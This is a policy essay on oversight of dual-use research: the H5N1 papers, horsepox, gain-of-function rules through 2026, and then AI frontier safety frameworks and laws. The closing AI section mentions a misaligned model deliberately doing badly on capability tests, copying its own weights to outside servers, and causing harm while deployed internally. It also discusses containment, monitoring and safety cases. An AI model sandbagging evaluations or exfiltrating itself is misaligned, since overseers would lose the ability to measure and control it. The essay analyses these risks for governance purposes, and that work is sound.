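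On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would not make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, or experiment with live ones that already spread between ferrets. The journals held back the papers in the meantime.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16–17, including researchers involved in the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and edited versions under tight security and agreed that editing these papers was not workable, because nobody had a system for deciding who could see the details or for keeping them confidential once scientists in many countries had them. Some participants also said a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. The group preferred publication in full, after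 an effort to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety and security. It also wanted the pause to continue until authorities had set conditions for further experiments.

When NSABB met again on March 29–30, it had revised manuscripts, unpublished data on H5N1 in nature and a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

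The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne between ferrets. It also saw more value in the data for monitoring outbreaks, and worried that other countries might cooperate less on pandemic flu if the United States withheld useful information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus did seem to have both properties, so his paper could directly help an attacker. They also doubted that knowing the mutations would help monitoring much in the short term, since the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing monitoring was too slow to catch it. On April 20 the director of NIH announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board's recommendations.

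Fouchier still needed a licence from the Dutch government, which treated sending his manuscript abroad as an export of sensitive technology. Officials considered export control the only legal tool they had, according to a timeline published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. Many scientists called the requirement censorship, and Fouchier applied under protest. If he had published without a licence, he might have faced up to six years in prison (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). The government granted the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

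Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway to establish that researchers did not need export licences to publish, and lost in September 2013. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports the court's view that exceptions to the rules should be narrow and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work counted as basic research. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because Fouchier had applied for and received a licence, which left nothing for the lower court to decide. The Dutch courts therefore never settled whether a government may require a licence for a paper like his.

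### Copying the virus and letting it escape

Critics of the research worried that someone might copy the virus to attack people, and that the existing virus might escape by accident. NSABB's advice mainly addressed the first risk. Its members feared that the details would help "some person, organization, or government" make similar viruses to do harm.

In *A Plea for Caution*, Viktor Müller (2012), a theoretical biologist in Budapest, thought that the studies had produced important insights but objected to keeping the more dangerous virus alive. He argued that the chance of an escape would grow with time and with the number of laboratories that held the virus. He wanted at most a few laboratories at the highest containment level to work with it, and no live stocks without a clear and valuable goal. Participants in the WHO meeting, however, saw no purpose in destroying viruses that were useful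 for research, and noted that the laboratories storing them had had no safety breaches.

Editing the papers could not settle that disagreement. The virus already existed, and the chance that it would escape from Fouchier's laboratory depended on the building, the equipment and the staff, which deleting a methods section would not improve. But a would-be attacker did not have the virus and might have needed the methods section to make it.

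Publication could still affect accidents elsewhere. Tom Inglesby, who then directed the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, made this point to a Senate committee six days after NIH accepted the board's advice. Inglesby (2012), in *Biological Security*, reasoned that scientists publish partly so that others can repeat and extend their work, so more laboratories would make such viruses and the risks of accidents and misuse would both rise. Mistakes happen even in high-containment laboratories. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and China accidentally infected themselves, and at least one passed the virus on. According to Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, NSABB had also considered accidents by people who copied the experiments, but at first treated them as secondary.

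Inglesby's argument is sound, but the plan that NSABB favored in December would probably have done little about the accidents he described. The government intended to send the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need. Some of them would be the people best able to make the virus lawfully, and so to have an accident with it. To prevent accidents, whoever approved the requests would have had to ask about each applicant's laboratory as well as their purpose. But *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the details, since one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one journal was international.

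Inglesby also disputed supporters' argument that publication would help health officials by letting them watch for the published mutations in wild viruses. Laboratories had submitted only 160 partial H5N1 gene sequences to the main public database in the previous year, and officials would kill the birds in an infected flock whatever mutations they found. He accepted that the research had scientific value and would have favored open publication if the consequences of a mistake were less grave.

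### Could review make later research safer?

A defender of review can reply that it is valuable because it affects later research and oversight. A scientist who expects trouble publishing may choose a safer experiment, and a dispute over a paper may lead officials to look at the laboratory that produced it.

The H5N1 dispute supports the second half of this reply. The researchers who signed the 60-day pause extended it until January 2013. They made no more of these viruses for about a year, which reduced both risks during that time. The WHO participants called for an urgent review of the containment needed for future work. NSABB found that both groups had worked under rigorous biosafety conditions, but also advised reviewing the rules in case engineered viruses had greatly altered properties.

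In February 2013 the US health department set new conditions for funding experiments that would make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. Researchers had to show that they could manage the biosafety and biosecurity risks and that no safer method would answer the same question. Officials above the funding agency could refuse the money. Epstein treats this framework as the basis for all later US policies on research that might create a pandemic virus. It has an advantage over reviewing papers because it applies before the experiment is done. If officials turn down a proposal, nobody makes the virus under that grant, so it can neither escape nor be obtained by someone who would misuse it.

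It is uncertain how much publication review contributed to any of this. Fouchier had described his results in Malta before NSABB saw the manuscript, and people like Müller objected to the live virus regardless of what the journals printed. Safety rules might have followed even without the dispute over the papers. The board itself said that agencies should identify dual-use problems early in a project rather than once a manuscript was ready.

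There is less evidence of deterrence. Nobody has counted the experiments that scientists gave up because they expected a difficult review, and journals gave them little reason to expect one. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) reports that editors almost always published such papers in full, usually after asking for more detail on biosafety and biosecurity. That detail may help other laboratories work more safely, but editors receive it after the experiment is over, and the researchers have an obvious reason to present their precautions in a good light.

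### The horsepox paper

In September 2017 a National Academies committee concluded that the government's efforts to prevent misuse of biology research had serious shortcomings, as WRVO's *Efforts To Prevent Misuse Of Biomedical Research Fall Short* (2017) reported. A paper published in the journal *PLOS ONE* in January 2018 illustrated some of them. Ryan Noyce and two colleagues had made horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, and critics said the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate.

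The journal's committee on dual-use research reviewed the manuscript, decided that the benefits outweighed the risks and approved publication. As with H5N1, the review came after the researchers had made the virus, and the press had already reported on the work in 2017. Rejecting the manuscript could have kept the methods out of that journal but could not have hidden that the project had succeeded.

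The 2012 policy would not have caught the project earlier. Its list includes smallpox but not horsepox, and it applies only to research that the US government funds or conducts. A drug company had paid for this work at a Canadian university. The case also differed from H5N1 because critics worried less about the virus itself than about someone using the method on smallpox, and even perfect containment of the horsepox virus would not have addressed that concern.

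### Screening preprints

Journals can review only what scientists send them, and many biologists now post manuscripts on bioRxiv, a free public server, before a journal has accepted them. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to find out how much dual-use material appears there. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for policy terms and the names of dangerous agents and techniques, which left 2,361. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern and three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The other five, which the team devised, covered technical detail such as production methods. The model scored each preprint three times, and an average of 3 or more on any criterion counted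 as a flag.

GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints it scored. This rate doesn't apply to bioRxiv as a whole, because the keyword search had already removed more than 95% of the preprints and the model never scored the other 1,361 that remained. A flag also doesn't mean that a paper is dangerous. One criterion covers any research involving a pathogen that could plausibly cause a pandemic, which would include a good deal of ordinary vaccine research. The scores depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the preprints an average of 1.16 across all criteria, while a second model gave an average of 0.19. GPT-4.1's repeated scores agreed well enough for exploratory work on eight of the 17 criteria, but didn't reach the usual standard for firm conclusions on any of them.

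Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say their results map what information is available and do not measure whether anyone could use it to cause harm. They did not read the methods sections, where most usable detail would be, and no large group of human experts checked the scores. Their results do show that scientists routinely post summaries of work that touches on official categories of concern. Because they did not assess laboratory safety, their results have no direct bearing on accidents.

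One proposal is for journals to publish abstracts openly and restrict detailed methods to authenticated researchers. NSABB wanted something similar in 2012. Some genetic databases already control access this way, so it looks technically manageable, but someone would still have to decide who qualifies.

### Evans's objection to a hard line

Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how governments handle security risks in science, thinks the whole approach rests on a mistake. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022), he argues that American policy drew a hard boundary around a few pathogens and around knowledge that someone could "directly" misapply, then put most of its effort inside that boundary, even though new dangers are most likely to appear outside it. His main example is a group of drug developers who used AI to predict whether molecules were toxic. As an exercise, they had their system look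 for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 that were probably lethal. They had worked on the technology for years without considering misuse, and a list of pathogens would not have prompted them to.

Evans traces the problem to an assumption that science is safe as long as the scientists mean well and officials keep bad people out. In his view, risk also depends on what funders reward, what students learn and who sits on review panels. He proposes that researchers and funders ask about security throughout a project, and that social scientists and security experts join the panels that judge proposals. His argument applies to both accidents and attacks, because he expects new threats to come from unintended consequences and natural evolution as well as malice.

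The horsepox case fits this criticism well, since the work fell outside the 2012 policy's list. The H5N1 case fits less well, because highly pathogenic bird flu and increased transmissibility are both on the policy's lists. Epstein concludes that the policy would have covered the two H5N1 projects if it had existed when the researchers proposed them, so the problem there was mostly that the policy came too late. Evans himself considers lists essential, though of very limited use for new threats.

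His alternative is also hard to put into practice because reviewers cannot examine all of biology closely. In 2007, NSABB recognized that almost any life science could be misused, so it created the narrower category "of concern" to let reviewers concentrate on a small number of projects. Evans suggests trying different forms of oversight and recording the results, which is reasonable given how little anyone has measured. But a funder with ten thousand proposals and a few security experts would still need a way to choose which to read first.

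## What happened when one biology policy had to cover both accidents and attacks?

After the H5N1 dispute, American officials put less effort into checking manuscripts and more into deciding which experiments to fund. From 2014 to 2026 they issued a series of policies on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and they increasingly asked the same reviewers to consider both accidents and attacks. This clearly helped in one way, because federal reviewers could now examine an experiment even if it didn't look useful to an attacker. It also caused problems, because a single rule about what to review or how to punish violations rarely suits both risks. Many complaints concern vague wording, but officials also wrote vaguely when they kept the risks apart.

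### The 2014 funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Most of it is routine genetics, and the policy disputes concern experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread. In October 2014 the White House halted new federal funding for experiments expected to have either effect on influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two lung diseases that can be severe. It asked scientists who already had grants for such experiments to stop voluntarily.

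Accidents were the main trigger for the pause, since the announcement followed that summer's lapses at government laboratories. The White House itself decided to pause a whole class of experiments, and it wanted a study of risks and benefits before it settled on a lasting policy. An article in Scientific American welcomed the pause and questioned one of the main benefits that supporters of the research claimed. It argued that methods for predicting which flu strains might cause a pandemic were largely untested and had never identified a risky strain beforehand.

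### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Tom Inglesby and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, published the best-known estimate of the accident risk in 2014. They took the infection rate from records of high-containment laboratories and the chance of wider spread from outbreak models. They needed the models because the recorded infections involved germs that mostly don't spread easily between people, while an engineered flu virus might.

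| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection in one laboratory in one year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 2 million | 1.4 billion |
| Published estimate of expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

At the high end, 0.2% times 60% is 0.12%, which Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded to 0.1%. Multiplying that by 1.4 billion deaths gives an average of 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. If a thousand laboratories did such work for a year, about one would start a pandemic.

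The low-end figures are inconsistent, because 0.01% of 2 million is 200, not 2,000. Michael Selgelid's ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), quotes a summary of these figures along with a second set, based on data from a different source, that puts the chance of a pandemic at 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year and expected deaths at 10,000 to 10 million. Both low estimates would be correct if the mildest pandemic killed 20 million people, so the 2 million is probably a slip.

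Multiplying these estimates by the number of high-containment laboratories would also be a mistake. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 1,362 biosafety level 3 laboratories in the United States in 2008, but very few of them were making flu viruses more transmissible.

Ron Fouchier, who had made one of the two H5N1 viruses, started from the same data but calculated that such work, done with his laboratory's special precautions, would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years, a risk 3 million to 33 million times higher. Both estimates cover only how often a pandemic would start, not how many people it would kill. They differ because Fouchier used a much lower probability that a virus would infect someone and get out, to reflect his precautions.

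Fouchier reasonably argued that an average across many laboratories may overstate the risk at a very careful one. But his figure is believable only if practically nothing can go wrong outside the precautions he counted. CDC's accidental shipment of H5N1 in 2014 had shown that precautions for a known hazard offer little protection when nobody knows the hazard is there. If unforeseen failures had even a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic each year, the risk would be 33,000 times what Fouchier calculated.

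### How Gryphon Scientific compared accidents with attacks

NIH commissioned a fuller assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which finished it in 2016. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. It judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious.

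Gryphon used different methods for accidents and attacks because it had different kinds of evidence for each. Accidents leave records, so analysts can estimate how often equipment fails or people make mistakes, then simulate what happens if a virus gets out. Attacks on laboratories are too rare for that, and attackers choose when to act and adapt to the defenses they find. Selgelid notes that experts have long considered the risk of misuse especially difficult, perhaps impossible, to estimate with confidence. For deliberate acts, Gryphon therefore relied more on past cases and on judgments about what different kinds of attackers might want and be able to do.

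*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* combines accidents and misuse into one number. It doubles Gryphon's accident estimate to include misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. The arithmetic is right, but the doubling is a judgment, and including it in the calculation makes it look like a measurement. A review panel has the same difficulty when it must produce a single account of risks and benefits.

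### The 2017 framework, known as P3CO

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework called P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It required special review of proposed work that was likely to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen was one that researchers had made more virulent or transmissible, and that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many seriously ill.

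Unlike the 2012 dual-use policy, P3CO did not depend on foreseeable misuse, so it applied whether a pathogen might get out by accident or through theft. Reviewers asked whether the laboratory could do the work both safely and securely. The funding agency identified the proposals, a panel in the health department reviewed them, and the agency made the final decision. This combined review covered only a small number of projects, and the dual-use policy remained in force.

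### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House put both kinds of review into a single document. The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, China, prompted it, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. *U.S. Tightens Rules on Risky Virus Research*, SEJ's excerpt of a *New York Times* report, described the document's aim as preventing laboratory accidents that could start a pandemic.

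The policy still had separate triggers for the two risks. Category 1, dual-use research of concern, depended on the risk of misuse. Category 2, research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, covered escape by any route. According to an NIH notice, Category 1 now covered all select agents and most other pathogens in the two highest risk groups, compared with 15 agents under the 2012 policy. Researchers and their institutions were to identify projects in either category. The funding agency would then decide on Category 1 projects, while Category 2 projects also needed department-level review.

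Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance in many ways, though he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work.

Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analyzed a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who would have to apply the policy. The participants supported its goals but could not tell what it covered. They asked how to interpret "reasonably", "directly" and "highly transmissible". One said that researchers on campus changed the host range of fairly harmless organisms "all the time", and that reviewing every *E. coli* would be a lot of work. Another asked what a risk mitigation plan was supposed to contain, and whether it meant using a different organism or restricting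 who could read the paper.

Organizers chose participants through professional networks, not at random, so the workshop can't show how common these views were. It does show that experienced staff could read the same text and disagree about its scope.

### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on May 6, 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office and the national security adviser 120 days to produce a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*.

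The order's stated purpose was to improve both safety and security. At the signing, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya emphasized accidents, warning that a pathogen "might leak out by accident even and cause a pandemic" (Reason, 2025). But NIH's first steps also distinguished projects by who was doing the work. Its June 2025 notice, which the University of Maine summarizes, ended support for dangerous projects run by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, while NIH only suspended the others.

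The 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 with no policy. Scientists told *Science* that the order's wording was vague and could stop useful, low-risk studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The White House science office finally approved the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, 2026, and the administration released it on July 28. It replaces the 2012, 2017 and 2024 policies and leaves the select agent rules in place. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

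- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine's protection against it
- making it resist useful treatments or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include the uncontrolled spread of an agent, which could follow an accident or an attack, and an information hazard, which is knowledge that could lead to harm. The list resembles the Fink report's seven experiments of concern, but it has no separate entry for turning an agent into a weapon, the only Fink item that described an attack more than a property of the agent.

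Research that merely could produce one of these outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and the government may fund it after review. The lead scientist must declare in writing whether a proposal qualifies. A committee of at least five people at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits and draws up a plan to reduce the risks. A single federal board of officials and outside experts then checks, within 90 days if possible, that the project does not fall into the prohibited category. The board makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern.

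Violators can lose their current federal funding and any new life sciences funding for up to five years. These penalties apply both to people who deliberately make false declarations and to those who fail to recognize and report that an experiment has unexpectedly produced a prohibited result.

The policy bars federal money for any life sciences research in countries of concern, or with foreign institutions or individuals of concern, even if the experiment is harmless. In other countries, agencies must check that the laboratory meets American standards of biosafety and biosecurity.

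Publication review remains optional. Journals "should consider" setting up a procedure for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves an entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. An interagency group will monitor research that combines AI and biology.

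The policy doesn't sort its provisions by risk, and some could go under more than one, but most have a fairly clear main target.

| Provision | Main target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training and supervising laboratory staff | Accidents | Well-trained people make fewer mistakes |
| Stopping work when a result is unexpectedly dangerous, and reporting prohibited results within 24 hours | Accidents | The researchers did not intend the result |
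| Cybersecurity, restricted entry and controls on technology transfer | Hostile actors | These keep materials and data from thieves and spies |
| Ban on work with countries or entities of concern | Hostile actors | It depends on who is involved, however safe the laboratory |
| Warning journals about a manuscript, and optional journal review | Hostile actors | Editors can limit information but cannot contain a virus |
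| Funding ban on the seven outcomes | Both | An agent that nobody makes can neither escape nor be stolen |
| Federal review board | Both | Members must cover biosafety, biosecurity and law enforcement |
| Checks on laboratories in other countries | Both | They cover safety and security standards |
| Audits and penalties | Both | They apply to honest mistakes and false declarations |

The plan for reducing risks is less balanced between accidents and attacks than the funding ban. Apart from changes to the experiment itself, the policy's example safeguards are cybersecurity, restricted access, transfer controls, and managing what gets published. None is a containment measure, such as a more secure type of laboratory. The list is open-ended, so a committee could add one, but a committee that works only from the examples would mostly plan against theft and misuse.

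### The government's case and its critics

On a web page that shares the policy's title, ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, argues for combining the rules. It says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one, and will both prevent biosafety incidents and safeguard knowledge about risky experiments. HHS, the health department, adds that the new approach is based on the possible consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens. Bhattacharya wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and that those who fail to report them will be held accountable, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

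The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) disagreed that the standard was clear. ASM (2026) supported strong oversight but objected to broad definitions, high penalties and an ambiguous line between dangerous and "potential" dangerous research. It predicted that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research to detect, prevent and treat disease.

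Lipsitch had wanted stricter controls for years, but he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to "put a chill on" infectious disease research in general.

ASM is right that the policy is ambiguous. It bans projects with a "substantial risk" of a prohibited outcome, while those that "could potentially" produce one can go to the board. It defines "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, but gives no number or example to show where that becomes a substantial risk. A footnote adds to the ambiguity by directing reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines or treatments. Supporters can reply that the board will settle such questions case by case, but scientists have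 to sign their declarations before they know how it will rule.

### Where implementation stands

The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' guidance. Its opening section allows 180 days, until January 16, 2027, and its implementation section allows 120 days, until November 17, 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's official notice, uses 120 days, which is why news reports gave mid-November as the policy's expected start date. The agencies also had 90 days, until October 18, to set up the review board. Institutions have 180 days to create their own committees.

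Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 remain paused until both the guidance and the board are in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page on the current rules, still listed them as paused in early September 2026. There appears to have been no public notice of the finished guidance, the board or the list of entities of concern by early December, so there is no record yet of how the board treats real proposals.

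### What combining the risks gained and lost

Covering accidents and attacks together brought the largest gain in 2017, when projects to enhance potential pandemic pathogens were no longer exempt from special review just because their main danger was an accident. The 2026 policy extends the combined approach to many more experiments and gives scientists one board to deal with. Experts on accidents and experts on attacks will also read the same proposal, so they can notice if a measure against one risk makes it harder to guard against the other.

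Dropping the list of pathogens is a separate improvement that officials could have made in a policy about misuse alone. For example, the seventh outcome might have covered the horsepox project if reviewers considered that virus extinct. However, a ban on federal funding would not have stopped privately funded work.

The clearest problem with the combined policy's scope is its exemption for computational work. The exemption makes sense for accidents, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but much less sense for misuse, because someone else can copy the design and build it. Nextgov reports that leading technology executives and scientists had warned a month earlier that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that keep bad actors from obtaining biological weapons. A policy aimed only at misuse would probably have treated dangerous designs more strictly, though it might also have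 burdened much harmless research.

The penalties present a similar problem. The threat of losing up to five years of funding may deter someone from lying on a form. But a scientist who discovers late that an experiment has gone wrong faces the same maximum penalty and may hesitate to report it. Laboratories had also raised this worry about the select agent program. Officials could fix this by protecting people who promptly report an honest mistake, without separating the policies.

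The vague wording has causes besides combining the two risks. Workshop participants found the 2024 policy confusing even though it kept misuse and pandemic pathogens in separate categories. One remembered the 2017 definitions, which combined the risks, as "more clear-cut". That is one person's opinion, but the 2017 framework does show that a combined rule can be narrow. Combining the risks may still have encouraged broad phrases, since "significant negative societal consequences" has to cover both an outbreak and a published recipe. Numbers or worked examples would have made the wording clearer for both.

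The government has not merged all its rules on biological research. In August 2026 NIH proposed a separate biosafety policy that would replace its old recombinant DNA guidelines and, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026), expand their scope to all biohazards. NIH (2026) says the draft would require laboratories to report any incident at the two highest containment levels and any confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infection. These duties would apply to ordinary research with dangerous germs as well as to gain-of-function experiments that enhance them.

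## How do current AI laws and company frameworks divide the two risks?

In biology, the US government now sends research with accident risks and research with misuse risks to the same review board. Its AI policy is less complete. President Trump's main order on frontier AI is about hacking and never mentions loss of control. The voluntary accord he signed with six companies in September 2026 touches on both risks but sets the same checks for each. California and the European Union name loss of control, but they rely heavily on safety plans that companies write, and companies have promised little about it in those plans. The clearest division so far is in a proposal Microsoft published in December 2026, which is not law.

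### State and European laws

Much of the law depends on frontier safety frameworks, which companies began to publish after the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. A framework sets out how a developer will identify, measure and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. It typically includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the company will use, and the conditions under which the company would pause.

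The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both make use of developers' frontier safety frameworks, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing the act's Code of Practice, and those who sign must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks. In both places, a single document has to address misuse and loss of control.

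SB 53 also requires the framework to cover internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model has been released. This matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it, usually because the company has released it or someone has stolen it. A misaligned model could do harm from the developer's own servers months before release, when a law that applied only at release would not yet apply.

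Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The penalty could also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a promise to study a problem is much harder to break than a promise to shut down a model under stated conditions. The EU's code leaves companies less room for this because it specifies what a framework must contain.

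Two more states will soon have similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could be especially useful for a model that a company uses only internally, since few outsiders would otherwise notice a problem.

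### What companies promise in their frameworks

These laws rely on the frameworks, so what companies have written in them matters. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The last column of the table shows the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

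| Part of the framework | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Loss of control is one of the weakest areas in the company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues call the safeguards against it "vastly underdeveloped" and report that companies typically describe open research directions instead. The frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

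The study sorts safeguards into three groups, which cover the two risks unevenly:

- **Containment measures** are information security controls. They can stop a thief from taking the model weights, and they can stop a model from copying its own weights to outside servers, so they address both risks.
- **Deployment measures** include filters on what goes into and comes out of a model, monitoring of how people use it, and fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behavior. The study defines these as safeguards against misuse.
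- **Assurance processes** produce evidence that a model is safe when the other measures are not enough. This is where a company would have to explain most about loss of control.

One assurance process is a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. The developer may argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

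Evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability can address both risks, since a model that can't design a pathogen can't help a terrorist design one either. But that evidence comes from tests, and a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on them, whereas a malicious customer can't lower the score. The same capability threshold is therefore a less reliable trigger for loss-of-control safeguards than for misuse safeguards.

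Companies can reasonably defend their vagueness, because nobody has decades of experience with misaligned models and a research plan may be more honest than a promise the company doesn't know how to keep. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic. However, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already described measures a company could promise, such as restricting and monitoring a model as if it were an untrusted insider. A framework could at least state when those restrictions would begin and who could lift them.

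Other weaknesses affect both risks. Many companies describe important steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and don't make clear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some revisions also weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

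The percentages are a rough guide because the scoring involves judgment and measures whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. A company may also do more or less than it has written down, and it may have revised its framework since the 2025 scoring. But the finding on loss of control doesn't depend on exact percentages. In 2025, the industry's frameworks separated the two risks mostly in name, because they usually had specific safeguards for misuse and research plans for loss of control.

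### Executive Order 14409

US federal policy on frontier AI deals almost entirely with one kind of misuse. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to strengthen the government's own computer systems, help hospitals, banks and utilities defend theirs, and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It also gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models, which works as follows:

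1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
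4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to improve their defenses.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this review to create a mandatory license. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release, to find cybersecurity threats. But the order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

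The review might still identify some models that matter for loss of control, because a model that can break into well-defended computers would also have more ways to escape its developer's control. But a hacking test measures only capability, and active loss of control also requires inclination and opportunity.

The order also leaves a gap for models that companies use internally. A developer can volunteer a model during development, but the access period ends with a planned release, and an internal model may never have one. The order doesn't require anyone to report incidents either.

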